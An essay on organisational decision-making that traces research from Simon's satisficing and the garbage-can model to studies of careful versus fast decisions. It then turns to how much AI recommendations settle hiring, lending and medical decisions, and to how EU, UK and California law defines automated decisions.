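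A record of what the manager looked at can separate the programs without any new cases. A manager who adds up scores has to look at both numbers every time. A satisficer who checks quality first can reject the supplier with 3 and 4 without looking at its price, but must check the price of the supplier with 8 and 7. A manager who cares only about quality never looks at a price. A think-aloud transcript, or a screen that shows each number only when the manager clicks on it, would provide this record.

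Some differences between programs may be impossible to detect. The psychologist John Anderson argued in 1978 that if a theory combines a way of storing information with a process that works on it, one can usually construct another theory that stores the information differently, changes the process to compensate, and predicts the same behaviour. Timing and brain measurements may narrow the choice, though they too need interpretation. This matters less for organisations than for psychology. A firm that wants to know why it keeps choosing expensive suppliers needs to know whether its managers look at prices, but has little reason to care how they remember those prices.

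Soelberg thought that the difficulty of the task determines whether the steps matter. If people have all the relevant information and enough time to process it, a theory that goes directly from the information to the best answer may predict their choice, however they reach it. In a complex situation they have to stop before they have finished, so their choice depends on what they have looked at so far. He saw this as the key to the dispute between optimising and satisficing. It is a good guide to where each theory will predict well, but it doesn't settle which one describes how people decide in simple cases, where both predict the same choice.

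Soelberg also gave a practical reason for preferring programs in terms that the decision maker would recognise. One could describe a chess player by the average distance the pieces move or the ratio of pawn moves to other moves, and perhaps use these figures to predict quite reliably. But a researcher who is free to invent variables can find a new combination to fit each batch of data. Restricting the theory to things that players think about, such as control of the centre, makes this harder. However, the same restriction would exclude influences that people don't think about, such as the position of a pair of stockings.

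### How the rival views explain the results

An optimiser can accept the department store's 95 per cent without giving up anything. Suppose the number of items sold is proportional to p^(−e), where p is the price and e, the elasticity, measures how strongly customers react to it. If each item costs c, the profit is proportional to (p − c) · p^(−e), which is highest at

p = c · e/(e − 1).

Dividing the cost by 0.6 is the same as setting e at 2.5. The buyer therefore priced goods as if a 1 per cent rise in price would cut sales by about 2.5 per cent, which may have been roughly true. Friedman would add that the store could have discovered the rule by trial and error.

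The two accounts predict different prices when conditions change. If a rival opened across the street and e rose to 4, the best price for the $5.50 item would fall from about $9.17 to $7.33. A buyer following the recovered program would still charge $8.95, and would cut the price only after the goods had failed to sell. Cyert and March tested their program in one store under ordinary conditions, so the results support it as a description of what the buyer did but provide little evidence about whether the buyer could have done better. An optimiser who cares only about prediction should also accept a network in place of a theory of profit if the network predicts more accurately.

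The garbage can theory is also consistent with the pricing result, which March helped to produce, because pricing new goods, like reordering parts, depends little on timing. The company considering electronic data processing fits the theory better, since March and his co-authors later used the computer as their example of an answer looking for a question. To tell whether this company started with the answer, an observer would need to have recorded what people there were complaining about before anyone suggested a computer. The fund data slightly support the theory, because larger management teams were harder to predict, but a team may also be unpredictable because its members collectively know more.

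Those who hold the practice view can cite Soelberg's students as evidence, since they appear to have settled on a job first and produced the comparison later. They object that the method of the other studies assumes what it is supposed to find, because a researcher who codes every remark as a search, a test or a stopping point will end up with a program made of those steps. *Making Choices Rational* contends that Simon studied the limits of rational choice without ever questioning the premise of rationality. Soelberg had looked for a feature that would distinguish decisions from other behaviour and given up, because nearly anything a person does can be described as a choice.

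A program coded in this way can still make false predictions, and it can be tested against a rival explanation. Someone who thinks the trust officer acted from habit could write down the habit, perhaps as a list of companies he usually bought, and see whether it matched more than 24 of the 29 selections. If it did, the searches and tests in Clarkson's program would be unnecessary.

Practice theorists would be more interested in the program's nine wrong predictions for the department store's new goods than in its 188 correct ones. Perhaps the buyer had seen a similar dress at a competitor's, or remembered that the colour had sold badly the year before. Cyert and March could add a branch for each reason and test the longer program on the next 197 items. If the same few reasons kept turning up, the errors would decline and the program would come closer to fully describing the job. If the errors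 stayed at about nine and the reasons were new each time, that would favour Suchman's view that every description of this kind leaves something out.

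## Do better decision procedures give better results?

A program that correctly predicts a manager's every choice may still be a bad way to make those choices. Cyert and March predicted a department store buyer's prices to the cent, but the buyer could have been overcharging for years. Simon thought organisations could decide better by improving their procedures. If he was right, those that search and analyse more carefully should get better results on average. His rivals have reasons to expect a smaller effect. Competition may already have removed the worst procedures, as Friedman argued, and in the garbage can model the result depends largely on what else is happening at the time. If Starbuck was right that people mostly find their reasons after acting, careful analysis may not affect the result at all.

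### How researchers measure a procedure

The management scholars James Dean and Mark Sharfman developed one of the best-known scales for procedural rationality. They put five questions to several people involved in each decision, who answered on a scale from one to seven:

1. How extensively did the group look for information?
2. How extensively did it analyse the relevant information before deciding?
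3. How important were quantitative techniques?
4. Was the process mostly analytical or mostly intuitive?
5. How well did the group focus on crucial information and ignore the rest?

The first four questions mostly measure how much analysis a group did, but Simon's definition required appropriate deliberation, which can be brief. A chess master who recognises the right move in five seconds would score low on all four. In Stigler's example, a buyer who wants one item should stop after three enquiries, but a buyer who made six would score higher. If every firm already searched exactly as much as was worthwhile, we would have little reason to expect firms with higher scores to do better. A positive relationship between scores and success therefore suggests that many organisations analyse too little, provided nothing else explains it.

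Dean and Sharfman (1996), in *Does Decision-Process Matter*, studied 52 strategic decisions at 24 companies. They counted a decision as effective to the extent that it achieved the goals managers had set for it at the time. Decisions made with more procedural rationality were more effective, and those involving more political behaviour, such as bargaining, forming alliances and lobbying, were less effective. Both relationships held after they allowed for how favourable the company's environment was and how well it had carried out the decision.

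In *The Relationship Between Procedural Rationality and Political-Behavior in Strategic Decision-Making* (1993), Dean and Sharfman found that procedural rationality and political behaviour were largely independent of each other. A team can analyse a merger thoroughly while its members lobby for their own departments, so improving the analysis won't necessarily stop the lobbying.

However, the sample is only 52 decisions, so a simple correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be statistically significant at the usual level. If the true correlation were 0.2, most studies of this size would miss it, and those that detected it would overestimate it. Dean and Sharfman's result is therefore better evidence that procedure has an effect than of how large the effect is.

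### Careful or fast?

More analysis takes longer, and a late decision can be worse than a rough one. In 1984 James Fredrickson published two studies, one with Terence Mitchell, that seemed to show when this happens. He described a business problem to executives and asked how their own firm would deal with it, to measure how comprehensive its procedures were. Firms with more comprehensive procedures were more profitable in the paint industry, which was stable, but less profitable in the forest products industry, which was unstable. A natural explanation is that information in an unstable industry goes out of date before a firm has finished analysing it.

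Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, found something different in an industry at least as unstable. She and her colleagues interviewed the top managers of eight American microcomputer firms in 1984–85, asking mainly about facts and dates. Four firms took six weeks to four months to make the decisions she studied, and the other four took six to 18 months. The fast firms used as much information as the slow ones, and often more. Their managers tracked orders, cash and engineering schedules daily or weekly, while one of the slow firms spent about six months forecasting technical trends.

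The fast firms also compared several options at once. One, which Eisenhardt calls Zap, needed money and negotiated with several possible partners while preparing a share offering, bank loans and a venture capital deal. When its preferred partner withdrew, it quickly made a deal with the second choice. Three of the four slow firms considered one option at a time and looked for another only when the first had failed, much as Simon's satisficer does. Presidential, for example, spent nine months on one product, and when that failed, finding an alternative took another five months. Searching in sequence saves effort if the first option is likely to be good enough, but it can be slow if options often fail.

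The firms that decided quickly did better afterwards. Two of them were losing money when Eisenhardt studied them, so wealth alone does not explain their speed. One slow firm, Omicron, replaced its chief executive, sped up its decisions, and increased its sales by 50 per cent in a year. But a new chief executive changes many things at once, and Eisenhardt called the evidence on performance "tenuous".

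Forbes (2007) offers a way to reconcile these findings by arguing that "instability" is too general a concept. An industry can change quickly and still produce plenty of useful information, as the microcomputer industry did for anyone who checked the day's orders. In another industry, the figures that matter may not exist yet, or may support several conclusions equally well, so more analysis won't help. Forbes also points out that researchers theorise about the quality of decisions but usually measure firms' performance, even though a sawmill's profits, for example, also depend on interest rates and house building.

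### Decisions that fall out of use

Paul Nutt of Ohio State University avoided this problem by following individual decisions. Nutt (1999), in *Surprising but true*, reports on 356 of them, made in businesses, public agencies and non-profit organisations in the United States and Canada. He counted a decision as successful if the organisation put it to use and was still using it two years later. About half failed to stay in full use. The results varied a good deal with how the manager had begun:

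| How the manager set the direction | Decisions | Still in use after two years | Still in full use after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Started from a ready-made solution | 131 | 56% | 42% |
| Analysed a problem | 92 | 55% | 44% |
| Set an objective and left the means open | 107 | 70% | 58% |
| Showed that comparable organisations did better | 26 | 96% | 92% |

More than a third of the decisions began with a solution, which gives some support to the garbage can theorists, who thought solutions often come first. Starting with a problem worked no better, which is harder to reconcile with Simon's account. Nutt's explanation is that people define the problem too quickly and then search only within that definition. The Ohio Department of Claims, for instance, had a growing backlog of social security appeals and tried to clear it by handling similar claims together. The department had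 a procedure for analysis, but didn't use it to find out why the backlog was growing. The backlog reached a year before the director noticed that a loophole in the law had made more people eligible.

Managers considered several options in fewer than a fifth of the decisions. When they did, the success rate rose from 56 to 70 per cent. That agrees with Eisenhardt's finding, although the two studies used quite different methods and organisations.

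Nutt's measure of success has a serious weakness: it records whether people accepted a decision, not whether it did any good. A merger counted as a success once the companies had completed it, even if it later lost money. An idea that a manager tried and dropped because it didn't work counted as a failure. The measure therefore probably favours tactics that win people over. When managers put decisions into effect by involving the people concerned, 80 per cent lasted, compared with 53 per cent when they simply gave orders, but people may keep using a poor system because they helped to choose it.

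### Averages over many studies

Samba and colleagues (2021), in *Method in the madness*, combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis to estimate how comprehensiveness relates to firms' results, on average. They found positive relationships, but concluded that these were probably an artefact of subjective measures, in which managers rate their own firm's success. If the relationship holds only for such measures, it may show little more than that satisfied managers remember being thorough. Miller and McKee (2021), in *Decision comprehensiveness and the outcomes of firms*, reanalysed the evidence and disagreed that the relationships were an artefact. They also rejected the conclusion that it matters little how long researchers wait before measuring results.

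A newer meta-analysis, *Fast or Slow* (Kolev, Dykes and colleagues, 2025), combined 127 studies of how quickly firms make decisions, carry them out and respond to competitors. It found an average effect of 0.21 for decision speed on performance. If we read this as a correlation, about 57 per cent of the faster half of firms would be in the better-performing half, compared with 43 per cent of the slower half. This is a useful advantage, but a weak basis for predicting how any one firm will do. The effect also varied with the firms' circumstances and the researchers' methods. A meta-analysis of new ventures in Jin's *Knowledge Problems and Entrepreneurial Strategy* (2023) likewise found that the value of both speed and comprehensiveness depended on conditions inside and outside the firm.

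Eisenhardt's fast firms were careful in several ways, so the speed figure doesn't show that careless decisions are better. It does suggest that how soon people did their analysis is important, and a scale of how much analysis they did leaves that out.

### What one result can show

Suppose 60 per cent of decisions succeed when a firm uses a careful procedure and 50 per cent when it uses a careless one. Most firms would pay a good deal for that difference. The directors learn that a decision succeeded, but not how the managers made it, and beforehand they thought the two procedures equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the managers were careful is now

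0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 55%.

If the decision had failed, the probability would be 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44 per cent. Either way, the directors have learned very little about the procedure.

Observing more decisions makes the difference easier to detect, but only slowly. If a careful firm and a careless firm each make ten decisions, the careless firm will have more successes about a quarter of the time. A researcher needs about 390 careful decisions and as many careless ones for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. Graded measures of success, like Dean and Sharfman's, require fewer decisions because they contain more information than a plain yes or no. A bank makes enough loans to reach that number easily, but no company makes enough acquisitions.

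People judge procedures by single results. In experiments published in 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described decisions, such as a surgeon's choice to operate, and varied only the outcome. People rated the same choice as worse when the patient died, although the surgeon had known the same things in both versions.

### Flattering memories and easy problems

Knowing the result can also change what people report about the procedure. In an experiment published in 1975, Barry Staw had groups of students estimate a company's future sales and earnings, then told some groups, chosen at random, that they had done well and others that they had done badly. The groups told they had done well described their discussions as more open and their members as more united. A researcher with only the questionnaires would have concluded that open discussion improves forecasts.

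Biased recall is a particular risk for Nutt's research. Ohio State News reports that he asked a senior official to suggest a decision, then interviewed two executives responsible for carrying it out. The officials may have suggested memorable cases, and the executives may have reconstructed a tidier process for the successes. Dean and Sharfman followed decisions over time, which protects better against this bias. Walter, Kellermanns and Lechner (2012) found that procedural rationality was important in 103 high-technology alliances, but they collected their data at a single point in time, so their result is more vulnerable to it.

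Better memories would not solve the remaining difficulty, which is that easy problems invite tidy procedures. Imagine 100 easy decisions, of which 80 per cent succeed, and 100 hard ones, of which 30 per cent succeed, however people make them. Managers are careful with 70 of the easy ones and only 30 of the hard ones:

| | Successes with a careful procedure | Successes with a careless procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
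| Easy decisions | 56 of 70 | 24 of 30 |
| Hard decisions | 9 of 30 | 21 of 70 |
| All decisions | 65 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

Careful procedures seem to improve results by 20 percentage points, although in this case they make no difference. If managers instead saved careful procedures for hard decisions, the same comparison would make those procedures look harmful.

There is some evidence that circumstances influence procedures. In *Procedural Rationality in the Strategic Decision-Making Process*, Dean and Sharfman (1993) studied 57 decisions and found that procedural rationality was related to competitive threat, outside control of the company and how uncertain the issue was. Each of these could also affect whether a decision succeeds. Their later study allowed for how favourable the environment was, which removes part of the problem, but a questionnaire is unlikely to capture everything that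 makes one decision harder than another. The same objection applies to Nutt's best tactic, showing that other organisations do better, because this is easier when they obviously do.

### A convincing test

To deal with these threats, a researcher would have to assign procedures at random to hundreds of decisions, so that easy and hard problems fall equally into both groups, and, before anyone knew the results, record what people did. Someone who didn't know which procedure each group had used would then measure the results.

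Studies that rely on documents meet some of these conditions. *Comprehensive versus speed* (2025) relates investors' reactions to the length of due diligence, the checks a company makes before buying another, so it does not depend on anyone remembering how thorough the buyer was. But a long investigation may mean that the buyer found something wrong, and investors' reactions are only forecasts of how the purchase will turn out.

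Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues came closer with a randomised trial published in 2020. They gave 116 Italian start-ups a course on developing a business, and taught one group to also treat its idea as a hypothesis and test it with evidence that could show it to be wrong. Those start-ups performed better and were more likely to switch to a different idea. A later article covering four such trials and 759 firms again found that the training improved performance, and that it led more entrepreneurs to abandon their ideas. Nutt's measure would have counted many of those abandoned ideas as failures, though giving up a bad idea early is one of the main benefits of testing it.

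These trials are the best evidence that a better procedure can cause better results. They involved small firms, where one or two founders can change how they decide after a few weeks of training. In a large company, the lobbying that Dean and Sharfman found harmful could also undermine a new procedure. A bank could run a comparable trial by randomly assigning loan applications to its usual procedure or a more thorough one. It should compare the total profit from all the applications in each group, after subtracting the cost of staff time, rather than the share of borrowers who repay, because a procedure could achieve a high repayment rate by rejecting almost everyone. A more thorough procedure that costs more than it adds to profits would be worse for the bank, even if it scored highly on Dean and Sharfman's scale.

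## Finding the decision in a complex system, with and without AI advice

To compare two procedures, a bank has to know which one produced each decision. This is easy if the bank assigned the procedures itself, but in most organisations it is hard to say who or what settled an outcome, and when. In a 1969 article and in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a book about the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison argued that the answer depends heavily on the theory an investigator starts with.

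### Missile sites in Cuba

In 1962 the Soviet Union shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites under construction. Analysts could identify them partly because Soviet crews had laid them out like the sites at home and had done little to hide them, even though Soviet leaders had taken great care to keep the shipment secret.

Allison examined the crisis with three models. The first treats a government as one rational chooser, so an investigator looks for a purpose that the visible sites could have served. Perhaps the Soviet leaders cared more about speed than secrecy, or wanted the Americans to find the missiles. The second treats government action as the output of large organisations that follow standard procedures, much like March and Simon's performance programs. On this account, the intelligence services handled the shipping, and secrecy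 was routine for them. The missile forces, which had never needed to hide a site at home, built the sites as their procedures specified. Soldiers who landed in sports shirts to pass as civilians formed ranks on the dock. The third treats government action as the result of bargaining among officials with different interests.

Standard procedures mattered on the American side too, where they weakened one of President Kennedy's main options, an air strike. In Allison's account, the Air Force had classed the missiles as mobile for other purposes, so its planners assumed that crews might move some of them before a strike. This was one reason it told Kennedy that a strike might miss some. Civilian analysts who looked into this a week later thought a strike had a much better chance, but by then Kennedy had chosen a naval blockade.

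Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond criticised all three of Allison's models in 1992. They thought he had oversimplified his rational chooser by giving little attention to conflicting goals or to what the opponent would do, which made it too easy for the other models to improve on. They also objected that simple procedures needn't produce simple or predictable behaviour. A chess program, for example, follows fixed rules and can still surprise its author. They thought the third model included so many factors that it was hard to derive predictions from it, and that it neglected the president's authority over the officials he was supposedly bargaining with.

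These are serious objections to the models as general theories. They weaken the explanation of the missile sites less, because it assumes only that crews built what they were used to building. A different difficulty is that, according to Soviet memoirs, a delegation that visited Cuba before the shipment reported that palm trees would hide the missiles. If Khrushchev believed this, the leaders had also relied on a false statement of fact. To compare the two explanations, we have to ask whether the Americans would still have found the missiles if the crews had used another layout, or if the delegation had reported accurately.

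### Tracing the premises

In Simon's terms, the standard layout and the report about the palm trees were both decision premises. His theory suggests a method for finding out who decided something, which we can call premise tracing:

1. **Fix the outcome.** Describe one event and what could have happened instead. "The Americans found the missiles before they were ready" will do, but "the missile crisis" is too vague.
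2. **List the premises.** Include the facts, goals, rules and default settings that led to the outcome, whether or not anyone discussed them at the time.
3. **Find who set each premise, and when.** Some will be much older than the event.
4. **Ask which change of premise would have changed the outcome.** Consider only changes that the people who set the premise could realistically have made.

If f turns the premises p₁, …, pₙ into the outcome y, premise i is decisive when the person who set it could have chosen some other value pᵢ′ for which

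f(p₁, …, pᵢ′, …, pₙ) ≠ y.

Several premises can be decisive at once, and sometimes none is. If a job requires both a degree and a driving licence, an applicant with neither would still be rejected if one requirement were dropped.

Suppose a firm receives 1,000 applications for two jobs. A model scores each from 0 to 100 and passes those with 70 or more to the recruiters. Fifty applicants pass, and staff interview them and hire two. The records will probably name a hiring manager as the person who decided, which is accurate for the two who were hired and the 48 who were rejected after an interview. But the score and the cut-off determined the other 950 rejections, about 95 per cent of all rejections, before anyone had read the applications.

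Suppose also that the score is ten times the average of two marks out of ten, one for experience and one for a test. Anna has 4 for experience and 9 for the test, so she scores 10 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 9) = 65 and does not pass. If the outcome is that no recruiter read her application, several premises are decisive:

| Premise | Who set it | Possible change | Anna's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
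| Cut-off of 70 | Head of recruitment | Lower it to 65 | 65, passes |
| Equal weights | Vendor of the model | 0.4 for experience, 0.6 for the test | 70, passes |
| Experience mark of 4 | Personnel department, which ignores part-time work | Count part-time work, making it 5 | 70, passes |
| Test mark of 9 | Anna | Get everything right | 70, passes |

It would be wrong to call any one of these four people the decision maker. Ben has 2 for experience and 3 for the test, which gives him a score of 25. None of the changes would help him, and even a model that counted only the test would give him 30, so it hardly matters for him who set the weights.

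The answers also depend on the first step. If the outcome is that Anna did not get the job, lowering the cut-off probably wouldn't have changed it, since only two of the 50 applicants who passed were hired. And if the firm always passes the 50 highest scores, any change that makes Anna pass also makes someone else fail.

Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, traced the hiring process in a municipality that was considering an AI recruitment tool. They represent such a process as a network of steps that each turn some information into other information, and they treat a question as a set of possible answers. The process can fully answer a question if what we know about the process rules out all but one of those answers. Rejected candidates may ask which step eliminated them and what would have changed the result. Someone judging an appeal needs to know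 what the decision was based on and whether people followed the procedure.

For senior jobs, a recruiter and the hiring manager each graded every application on a four-point scale, then met to agree a shortlist. A personality test by an outside firm, an interview and reference checks followed, and the hiring manager made the final choice. A candidate could therefore learn at which step they were rejected. But nobody formally recorded the grounds for the shortlist, which also drew on the assessors' broader impressions, so an appeal might never establish why someone was left off it. A model that stores its scores can be easier to trace than a meeting. However, answering a candidate's question may require information from both the vendor, which knows how the tool produces a score, and the municipality, which knows what it did with the score.

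### Premises from vendors, and premises that disappear

If the model is a general-purpose language model that recommends actions, its vendor may also have set some of the values. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, asks how far an organisation can change a model's recommendations by changing the instructions and context it supplies. Suppose a model that has to choose between options A and B picks B with probability p₀ when the description is neutral. Park measures how far its behaviour must shift before A is as likely as B with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

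d = ½ ln(0.5 / p₀) + ½ ln(0.5 / (1 − p₀)).

This is 0.51 when p₀ is 0.9 and 2.76 when p₀ is 0.999. If the vendor's training limits the model's shift to less than d, no rewording will reverse the recommendation.

Park used 20 scenarios to compare versions of Meta's Llama from before and after alignment training, in which developers adjust a model towards chosen values such as honesty and safety. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the context justified a change. Training also changed which stakeholders the model put first. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at least comparably rigid, but this evidence is indirect because Park had no versions of them from before alignment training. The scenarios were also invented. Some rigidity is desirable, since a model that any prompt could sway would be easy to misuse. But a firm that relies on such recommendations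 has a value premise that it cannot edit, although it can change vendors.

People who build models within the firm also set premises. Joshi and Chakraborty, in *AI in the Garbage Cans*, drew on 600 hours of observation and 67 interviews at three large banks between 2018 and 2020. The bank managers started with a problem and looked for a solution, while the data scientists looked for patterns in the data and treated them as solutions to possible business problems, much like the solutions in the garbage can model. Joshi and Chakraborty therefore adapted that model to include both groups. An investigator who begins with the manager's problem may miss a data scientist's earlier choice of what to model.

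Premises can also be lost before they reach the person who approves a decision. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, imagines an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarises it accurately, a manager who turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive who approves the recommendation. Even if each does competent work, the executive may never learn that the recommendation depended on a doubtful assumption. Hill calls this loss qualification attrition, which is close to March and Simon's uncertainty absorption. Hill distinguishes it from shortening, since a one-page summary can keep a crucial caveat that a long report might bury. The theory has no data behind it so far, but a researcher could test it by marking the caveats in the first document and counting how many reach the last.

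The person who set the decisive premise isn't always the one who should answer for the result. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, distinguishes the reasons for a government decision from the question of which official or institution is responsible for it, and outsiders need to know both. Anna's rejection may have depended on a weight that an engineer at the vendor chose, but the firm that used the model still owes her an explanation. American federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo proposes that agencies document each system they use in a decision. Because a new version can change a premise in thousands of later cases at once, Caputo also proposes that a large enough update to a system should count as amending the rule it applies.

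### Agreeing with the model 97 per cent of the time

Many organisations have a person approve each recommendation. Suppose a bank's model recommends approving or declining each loan application, officers make the final decision, and they agree with the model 97 per cent of the time. This does not show that the officers are rubber-stamping the recommendations, because most applications may be clear-cut, and careful officers who never saw the recommendations might have agreed with them just as often. Agreement can also be high by chance. If the model approves 95 per cent of applications, the officers approve 98 per cent, and the two sets of decisions are unrelated, they will agree on about 93 per cent (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02).

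To tell these cases apart, the bank has to change the recommendation and leave everything else in the file alone. It could take old applications that the model would approve, mix them into the officers' work as practice files, and show a random half of them with the recommendation "decline". Three groups of officers with identical records of agreement might then respond quite differently:

| Officers | Approve when shown "approve" | Approve when shown "decline" | Difference |
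| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge every file independently | 97% | 97% | 0 points |
| Nearly always copy the recommendation | 97% | 3% | 94 points |
| Read the file but lean on the recommendation | 97% | 60% | 37 points |

The difference is the share of these files in which the recommendation determined the outcome, provided no officer does the opposite of what the model recommends simply because the model recommends it. This is the fourth step of premise tracing, carried out by experiment.

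If the score contains information that the file lacks, a good officer should give it some weight, so a difference above zero is not a fault in itself. Rubber-stamping means following the score even when the file plainly contradicts it, so some of the practice files should contain such contradictions. The size of the change also matters, because officers who notice a badly wrong score may miss one that is wrong by a few points.

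Altering scores on real applications would harm applicants. A bank can instead ask officers to record their own view before they see the score, or compare applicants just above and just below the model's cut-off. If the cut-off is 70 and applicants who score 69 and 71 are otherwise alike, a jump in approvals between them shows the effect of the recommendation. Officers may also rely on the score more or less as they get used to it, so a test in their first week may not show how they use it in their second year. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) is about measuring such changes.

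### Experiments that varied the advice

Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington ran a similar test on hiring in 2025. They had 528 people screen applicants with simulated AI systems, some of which favoured a particular race. People who worked alone, or with a system that had no such preference, chose applicants of different races at equal rates. Those who worked with a biased system chose its favoured group up to 90 per cent of the time. Although participants could see the applicants' details, their review did not remove the bias. They were not recruiters filling a real vacancy, though, and might have taken more care if they had been.

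Doctors have also followed bad advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases and recommendations from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The doctors who received the flawed advice scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85 per cent for the others. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI, so training alone was not enough to protect them.

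*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment on pension investments. Every participant received AI advice that they were free to ignore, and the researchers varied what it recommended. The recommendations had a substantial effect on the portfolios people chose, but only part of the difference in advice carried through. A simple way to describe this is

final choice = own view + w × (advice − own view),

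where w is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who copies it. If one group hears "40 per cent in shares" and a similar group hears "60 per cent", and their final choices differ by 12 points on average, w is 0.6. (These figures are only an illustration.) The average can hide a lot, since 60 per cent of people copying the advice and 40 per cent ignoring it would give the same result as everyone going six-tenths of the way.

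Field evidence is scarcer, and some of it conflicts with the laboratory findings. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomly varied whether a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment before deciding whether to release an arrested person. They reported in 2023 that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. A judge has long experience and personal authority, and the assessment summarised facts that the judge could mostly find elsewhere. The laboratory participants had less of their own to weigh against the advice. Several workplace studies cited by Joshi and Chakraborty also found that experts often reject AI recommendations. An organisation therefore has to measure how far recommendations settle decisions in each job, because it can't infer this from a general human tendency to trust or distrust machines.

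### Three legal tests

Lawmakers face the same question when they give people rights over automated decisions, because they have to define when a decision is automated.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision. The word "solely" seems to let a firm avoid the rule by having an employee sign each result.

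The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that way out on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman in Germany a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a negative assessment of her. SCHUFA told her only roughly how it calculated scores and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, she could not get an explanation, because the lender did not know how the score arose and the agency would have no duty to explain it. Brännström and colleagues found the same gap between vendor and user in hiring.

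The court relied on a German court's finding that a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases. This finding has the same weakness as the 97 per cent agreement rate. Banks may refuse people with low scores because of the scores or because they also have low incomes and unpaid debts that any lender would notice. An experiment that altered the scores would give much better evidence of how strongly banks rely on them.

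In a later case, in February 2025, the court ruled on a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract of about €10 a month. It held that such people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure applied to their data, and that handing over a formula is not enough. It suggested that a firm might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is the fourth step of premise tracing applied to one kind of premise. Anna would learn from this that a higher experience mark would have got her through, but she might not learn that a different cut-off would have too.

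Article 22 may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, objects that the proposal would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Governments appear to have dropped that change in their first compromise text, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomes this removal. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps another change, which would let a firm treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could also have made it.

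The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks can start only once the European Parliament has settled its own position. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a Parliament draft from June largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions. The Swedish employers' body Svenskt Näringsliv reports in *Digital Omnibus* that a split in the largest party group had paused the Parliament's work. The existing Article 22 applies until the institutions agree.

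The United Kingdom has already replaced its general prohibition on automated decisions with conditional permission. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Organisations may automate most decisions with significant effects if they tell the people affected, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act doesn't fully define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far profiling determined the decision, and ministers can add detail by regulation.

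California's privacy agency wrote more specific rules, which cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and jobs. A decision is exempt only if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. An earlier draft also covered some technology that substantially helped a human to decide, but the agency removed that provision. The state's separate rules on job discrimination, in force since October 2025, do cover systems that only assist a human decision.

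| Law | Anna's unread application | Loan officers who agree with the model 97% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU, Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling | Automated | Automated if they draw strongly on the score |
| UK, 2025 Act | Automated | Automated if their involvement is not meaningful |
| California, privacy rules | Automated | Not automated if they understand the score, analyse the file and can overrule the model |

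A firm's argument that a person decided Anna's case by choosing the cut-off is unlikely to succeed under any of the three laws, since they concern human involvement in the decision on her application. The loan officers are harder to classify. California's test depends on what a reviewer knows, does and may do, so an officer could satisfy it and still follow the model every time. The SCHUFA test depends on the score's influence on the result, so it could cover that officer's decisions. But if a court infers influence from agreement alone, the test could also cover the decisions of an officer who reads every file and happens to reach the same answers as the model.

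### Where the optimisers and Luhmann's followers would look

An optimiser would start by defining the decision problem. On a statistics blog, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman defines a decision task by much the same parts as the classical model, usually adding a signal about the uncertain state. For a loan, the state is whether the applicant will repay, the actions are to approve or decline, the scoring rule is profit, and the signal is the score and the file. One commenter on her post objected that people can also make decisions when nothing is uncertain.

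With these parts in place, an optimiser can calculate where an officer's judgement matters. Suppose a loan earns 10 if the customer repays and loses 50 if not, so approving is profitable on average only if the chance of repayment is above 50/60, or about 83 per cent. An applicant whose score implies 80 per cent should be refused, because approving would lose 2 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2). But suppose the file shows that half of such applicants have a 90 per cent chance and the other half 70. The officer can then approve the first half and earn an average of 4 on each, so reading the file is worth 2 per application. If the score implies 60 per cent and the file can only move that to 50 or 70, reading it is worth nothing, because the officer would refuse either way.

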